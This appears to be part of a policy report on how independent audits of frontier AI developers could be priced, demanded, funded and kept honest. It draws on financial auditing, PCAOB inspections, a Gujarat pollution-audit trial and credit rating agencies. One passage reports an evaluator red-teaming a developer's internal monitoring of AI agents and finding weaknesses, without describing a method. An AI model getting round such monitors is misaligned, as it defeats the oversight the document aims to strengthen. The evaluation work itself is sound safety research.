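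The fixed costs are realistic for a small organisation. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. The break-even price is then

price = fixed costs / audits per year + compute per audit

| Audits sold per year | Price with ordinary testing | Price with intensive testing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $1.1 million | $3.4 million |
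| 10 | $1.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 5 | $3.1 million | $5.4 million |
| 3 | $5.1 million | $7.4 million |

The firm has time for 15 short audits or five deep ones. At full capacity, it could charge $1.1 million for each short audit, close to the lower end of the estimate for a moderate audit. It would lose money at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues suggest for a limited audit, unless the work took much less than a person-year.

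But there may not be enough clients to keep an audit firm busy. If ten developers each need one short audit a year, a single firm can do them all for $1.6 million per audit. Three firms splitting the work would have to charge about $4.6 million per audit or lay off staff, including some specialists. If the law required deep audits, the ten developers would need two firms, each doing five audits at $3.1 million per audit. So competition is easier to sustain when audits are deep or frequent.

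More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Two deep audits per developer would support four audit firms instead of two, but would double the developers' total bill to $62 million a year and require 80 assessors.

Developers could afford independent audits. A $3.1 million audit is less than 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, and about 0.6% for one at the $500 million threshold in Illinois.

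The audit firm would be more vulnerable. If it lost one of its five clients, its income would fall by $3.1 million and its costs by only $88,000. To make up the difference, it would have to lay off six or seven of its 30 employees. The firm's managers could worry about how a developer would react to a bad report even if the developer never threatened them.

METR's record shows how few clients there are today. Two pages on its website, *Updates* and *Featured Research*, list ten assessments between March and early November 2026. Six were of Anthropic alone and three of OpenAI alone. The tenth, the Frontier Risk Report, covered both companies as well as Google and Meta. Some of this work took little time. In March, one employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. At the earlier estimate of $2,800 a day, those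 three weeks would cost $42,000. That price wouldn't cover the research and training that made the employee good at this work, which METR's donors pay for.

Legal risk could raise prices further. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may face liability out of proportion to their fees, and so may refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. If insurance cost $5 million a year, instead of being part of the assumed $1 million, each deep audit would cost nearly $1 million more.

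Free access to models would lower the price of intensive testing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. If that access included enough tokens for the testing, the price of a deep audit with intensive testing would fall from $5.4 million to just over $3 million.

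Fees can't solve the shortage of people as easily. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield argue that the talent exists and that what's missing is a system that rewards independent evaluation. They say METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big auditing firms already have much of the expertise. Steady income should attract more people over several years. But METR has had difficulty filling its vacancies even with $71 million in commitments, which suggests that money alone isn't enough in the short run. Freedman has an interest in the outcome, since Fathom helped to draft the FRONTIER Act.

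The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questions whether a private market is worth building for so few customers. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Five deep audits a year would keep one firm busy but would not support competition. A government could also do the work more cheaply, at the $350,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress assumes, but only if it could hire the staff.

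### What makes developers buy audits

A legal duty is the most direct way to create demand for audits, but developers have to expect someone to enforce it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an annual audit for racial and gender bias. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. Frontier developers are much easier to monitor, but the Illinois fine for a first missed audit is below every break-even price in the table.

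Fortune also cites the conformity assessments that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as those used in lending. But the Act lets most providers do the assessment themselves, which limits the work it will create for outside auditors.

Mandatory audits may also be less useful than voluntary ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. But a company that wants to hide something is unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

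Liability protection instead rewards developers for getting audited. California's SB 813 relies partly on this reward because its audits are voluntary. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, and an audit would halve that chance by helping to show that the developer took reasonable care. The audit would then be worth $5 million a year to the developer, more than the $3.1 million price of a deep audit. The law is too new to show whether developers will respond. If a certificate gave too much protection, developers would look for the most lenient auditor, and people harmed by a certified model might have no remedy.

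Insurance could create demand for audits if insurers charged audited companies less. Protecting developers from liability would weaken that demand, because a developer that victims can't sue has less need for insurance. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that insurers can play this role only if liability laws are strong. They also warn that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could cause losses all over the world.

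Insurers have so far shown interest in audits but created little demand for them. The AI Underwriting Company, which specialises in insuring AI, has donated to AVERI. But Brundage and colleagues describe insurers asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers are holding back because they have no trusted outside assessments. If so, the law may have to require audits before insurers can get the information they need.

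Governments can also require audits of the AI systems they buy. American cloud companies selling to federal agencies generally have to hire an accredited assessor under the FedRAMP programme, so procurement rules have supported a similar market before. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing the same for frontier AI, with stricter requirements in health and defence. Such requirements would have less effect on a developer that could do without government contracts, and they wouldn't cover models used only internally.

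### Who pays and who chooses

A developer can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. The main arrangements differ in who controls each of these.

| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | It can replace an assessor it dislikes |
| The developer | The regulator | The regulator needs enough qualified assessors to choose from |
| Developers, through a pooled fund | The fund | Developers may control the fund or stop contributing |
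| Developers, through a levy | The state | It needs a new law and a fair way to divide the bill |
| An insurer | The insurer | It cares about losses it would have to cover, and not about all harm |
| Taxpayers | The state | Budgets and hiring rules limit the work |
| Donors | The assessor | Donations can dry up |

Direct contracts are the quickest to set up, so Anthropic is using one with Accenture. Anthropic has said it will fund the work itself because the work is urgent, but that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. She fears that developers would otherwise shop for favourable assessments, as bond issuers did for credit ratings before 2008.

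Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year. Ten deep audits cost $31 million in the example, so the fund would probably run out of qualified assessors before money.

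The plan would need to define capital spending carefully, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company might otherwise contribute much less than one that owns its data centres. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. That would help the fund start quickly, but would give the companies influence over its rules. Membership is voluntary, so a company could also stop paying after a damaging report.

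Their model is the German inspection association TÜV, which began when more than 20 business owners responded to an 1865 boiler explosion at a brewery by founding a group to inspect and insure boilers. This is good evidence that companies will sometimes pay for shared inspections without a law requiring it. But the owners faced a familiar danger to their own property, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company that built it.

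A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving the fund. The EU already charges the largest online platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05% of each provider's worldwide net income. Meta objected that companies reporting a loss paid nothing and left others to make up the difference. A levy on AI developers should be based on turnover or spending on computing, because a fast-growing developer may not make a profit for years. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would pay $10 million, enough for three deep audits.

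Letting the regulator assign auditors would be a smaller change, because each developer would still pay its own bill. Brundage has suggested such a rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. The rule wouldn't work well with only one or two capable audit firms, because the regulator would have little choice. Clark and Hadfield's market also relies on developers being able to choose a cheaper or faster private regulator. If officials make that choice, they have to compare prices and quality, or auditors will have less reason to improve.

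Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural buyers of accurate assessments because insurers have their own money at stake when they choose auditors. But an insurer has no financial stake in damage above its policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $500 million of damage or $50 billion.

None of these arrangements gives an assessor access to a developer's systems. Employees may also be afraid to talk to outsiders. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Koivula and Tlaie's plan would give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and would sanction companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would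 have no legal power to impose those sanctions.

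## What financial auditing shows about auditors paid by the audited

Companies that sell shares to the public have hired and paid their own auditors for about a century, so financial auditing offers the longest record of how such auditors behave and what it costs to keep them honest. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire and pay their own auditors from 2028.

### How auditors check a company's accounts

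The company writes its own accounts, and the auditor then works through roughly these steps:

1. Start from agreed rules. American companies follow generally accepted accounting principles, which settle questions such as when a sale counts as revenue.
2. Set a materiality level, which is the size of error that could change an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $50 million for a company that earns $1 billion.
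3. Work out where errors are most likely, and test the company's own controls, such as whether one employee can both approve and make a payment.
4. Take samples of transactions and compare them with contracts, bank records and replies from customers.
5. Give an opinion. A clean opinion means that the auditor found the accounts fair in all material respects. If the company refuses to correct a material error, the auditor gives a qualified or adverse opinion.
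6. Accept liability. Investors who lose money after a bad audit can sue the auditor, and regulators can fine it or bar it from auditing.

Materiality keeps the sampling affordable. Suppose customers owe the company $2 billion. In one common method, the auditor picks individual dollars at random from that total and checks the invoice that each dollar belongs to. The number of dollars to check is

sample size = 3 × total value / material error

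To test $2 billion of debts for a material error of $50 million, an auditor can draw 120 dollars at random from the total and check the invoice each belongs to, which means checking at most 120 invoices. If the total were overstated by $50 million, 2.5% of the dollars would be false, and the chance of missing all of them in 120 draws would be about 5%. An auditor who finds no false dollars can therefore be about 95% confident that the total is not overstated by $50 million or more.

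American law has required listed companies to have audits since the 1930s, but many companies bought them earlier because investors and lenders wanted reliable figures. The economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had auditors in 1926. Shareholders bear the cost of the audit and also lose money if the accounts are false.

Financial audits cost large companies a small share of their revenue. Koivula and Tlaie put the average audit fee in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Average revenue in the index is more than $30 billion, so a $10 million fee is about 0.03% of revenue. Small companies pay a much larger share. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of 1.14% of revenue in audit fees, compared with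 0.13% for those worth over $1 billion.

### Enron and the repair of 2002

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but it mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled its account.

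Andersen's clients deserted it, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which:

- bars auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial software, to companies they audit
- gives a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, the job of hiring and overseeing the auditor
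- makes the lead audit partner hand over to another after five years
- requires managers to assess the company's financial controls, and auditors to check that assessment
- created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked Congress to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

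The PCAOB inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and the others at least once every three years. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, according to the SEC (2026). A levy provides $306 million of that, with listed companies paying $280.3 million and brokers the rest. If the S&P 500 companies each pay $10 million a year for their audits, they pay $5 billion in total. The PCAOB's budget is about 7% of that, and it also covers inspections of many smaller companies' audits.

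### What the inspectors find

Inspectors record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
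| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Results are worse in other parts of the market. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

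These rates overstate how often audits go wrong, because the PCAOB mostly inspects audits it considers risky. The PCAOB (2026) also notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Even so, more than two decades after Enron, a fifth of the audits inspected at the four largest firms in 2024 lacked enough evidence.

The fall to 8% in 2025 is harder to interpret. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the four firms' rate would fall this far by luck alone, and finds that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove some findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law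 keeps the process confidential.

Outsiders can't tell from the published rates whether audits improved or inspectors detected a smaller share of the bad ones. The reported rate is the true rate of bad audits multiplied by the inspectors' detection rate. If bad audits had stayed equally common, a 60% drop in the detection rate would have produced the same fall from 20% to 8%. The same doubt would arise whenever a body that inspected AI auditors reported fewer bad audits.

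### A levy that politicians can still cut

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY, one of the audit firms the board oversees, according to the SEC (2026). AI institutes face the same difficulty in staying independent when they recruit from the developers they evaluate.

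The SEC must also approve the PCAOB's budget and levy each year, and it approved a 9.4% cut for 2026. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), automatic limits on federal spending also hold back $20.6 million this year, even though companies supply the money. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve, and plans to overhaul its inspections to spot bad audits sooner.

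Enforcement has also weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC is building its own group to pursue auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that enforcement may be moving there. If so, the drop in PCAOB cases may overstate the overall decline. The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would require the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

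A levy on AI developers could therefore spare taxpayers the cost of an inspector without making the inspector independent. Independence would also require the law to specify who can cut the levy and dismiss the board.

### Whether inspection worked, and what it cost

The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from comparing foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and that their clients manipulated earnings less.

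In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the staggered start of PCAOB inspections in the United States to study their effect on investors. They reported that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings after its auditor became subject to inspections, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study assigned inspections at random, but together they make it likely that the PCAOB did some good.

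The most expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley was the work on companies' financial controls. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million got extra time to comply. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that limit. Those that had to comply paid higher audit fees and reported earnings more cautiously, but on balance the requirement reduced the market value of small companies.

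In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies below the limit from having an auditor check their controls, and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to most companies with revenue under $100 million. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold avoids this problem from the start. But a small developer can build a dangerous model, whereas a small company's false accounts mostly hurt its own investors and lenders.

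### Changing who hires the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley left companies in charge of hiring their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies lose that power. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their emissions. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

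Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

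| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool, funded by the study |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

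Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. According to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants emitted too much particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the change came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors.

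Honest audits also reduced pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, the only ones likely to face severe penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by just 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The experiment could not show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests they had a separate effect, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses separately. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the rechecks might eventually have started taking bribes too. In both groups, about 30% of plants submitted no audit.

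The results allow a rough estimate of c/s, the cost of an audit divided by its chance of finding a violation. In a later survey, 43% of readings at plants under the old rules exceeded the limit. If auditors falsely cleared 29% of all readings, they missed about two-thirds of the violations. Cutting false reports by 80% raises the detection rate from about a third to about 86%. The table assumes that a recheck costs as much as an audit.

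| | Cost per audit | Detection rate | c/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | $480 | 32% | $1,500 |
| New rules, with rechecks | $1,080 | 86% | $1,260 |

These figures combine different samples, so the gap between $1,500 and $1,260 may not be real. But an audit that cost more than twice as much found violations at about the same cost per violation, or less. Duflo and colleagues also tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and brought benefits worth $7,300.

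### Rating agencies and competing AI auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into bonds and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked the grade could try another agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage bonds it had given its top rating in 2006. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings widened when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

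In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl expects the same from licensed AI auditors who compete for developers' business. They would meet the government's minimum and compete on speed and price, because "anything else is bad business". He argues that customers may not correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules, but some AI buyers may prefer a model from a lightly audited developer because it has more features and they don't bear the full risk.

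Scholl also doubts that penalties would help. The rating agencies were punished only after about a decade, and the punishment never threatened their survival, while an agency that refused to give generous ratings would have lost business at once. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Under Clark and Hadfield's plan, a private regulator would lose its licence if its clients fell short of the government's safety goal. The rating agencies faced no similar threat, since a 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings. That difference matters only if officials notice poor work before a disaster and are then willing to act. Scholl notes that governments have chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. If there were only two or three qualified AI auditors, revoking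 a licence would be even harder.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that supporters of licensing want. Gujarat's bonuses suggest a compromise in which a regulator assigns the auditors and pays the more accurate ones more, so that they compete on accuracy but not on price.

To pay auditors for accuracy, a regulator has to know the right answer. In Gujarat, engineers could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. An AI regulator could repeat some tests, but for other questions it would have to create cases with known answers, for example by having a developer add false entries to its logs and checking whether the auditor reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind. Such checks would show which auditors read the records carefully, but those auditors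 might still miss kinds of violations that nobody had thought to plant.

### Where AI differs from accounting

Financial auditing methods depend on profession-wide rules. PCAOB inspectors can decide that an auditor gathered too little evidence because written standards describe what is enough. The formula for sample size works because everyone measures errors in dollars. There is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is, so an AI auditor can't calculate how many failed hacking attempts make up a material error. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would at first have few standards for judging AI auditors beyond the auditors' own procedures.

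AI auditors would also depend far more on each client than accounting firms do. Andersen failed to confront a client that supplied less than 1% of its revenue, while the AI audit firm in the earlier example has only five clients. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in recent American history this incentive has not kept reporting reliable without a regulator. Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor therefore matters more in AI than in accounting. The assignments should probably last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems.

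An accurate financial audit stays accurate because it covers a year that has already ended, but an AI audit can be out of date the next day if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI audit's findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, and that new reviews follow major releases or incidents.

AI audits also lack readers who depend on them. An investor who relies on false accounts loses money and may sue, which gives shareholders and lenders a reason to demand honest auditors. Most victims of a cyberattack or engineered disease made possible by AI would have no connection to the developer. AI audits are therefore more like the pollution audits in Gujarat than like financial audits, because the people who drank the polluted water neither bought nor read the audits. Investors in AI companies care about lawsuits and lost sales, so a strong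 liability law would make some of them want a good audit.

### What the experience means for the cost of AI audits

The deep audit in the earlier example would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue a smaller share of its revenue than the S&P 500 company pays for its audit. Even if the developer released four models a year and each needed a review costing a quarter as much as the full audit, the total would rise to about 0.03% of revenue, the same share the S&P 500 company pays.

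Very low audit prices should worry a regulator. In Gujarat, a fee below the cost of taking samples was a sign that auditors weren't taking them. An AI regulator could estimate the cost of the tokens and hours an audit requires and question any auditor who charged much less. Some auditors might charge less because they have better software, so the regulator would need to repeat some of the work before accusing anyone.

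Inspecting the auditors would cost more, as a share of the price of the audits, in AI than in accounting. Ten deep audits cost $31 million in the earlier example, and 7% of that is about $2.2 million, enough for six inspectors at $350,000 per employee. They would have to understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and deceptive models well enough to judge other specialists' work, and they would have to cover as many fields for ten audits as for a thousand. If the inspection body needed 20 people, it would cost $7 million a year, or 23% of the price of the audits. The ten developers could easily afford $700,000 each, but the inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors.
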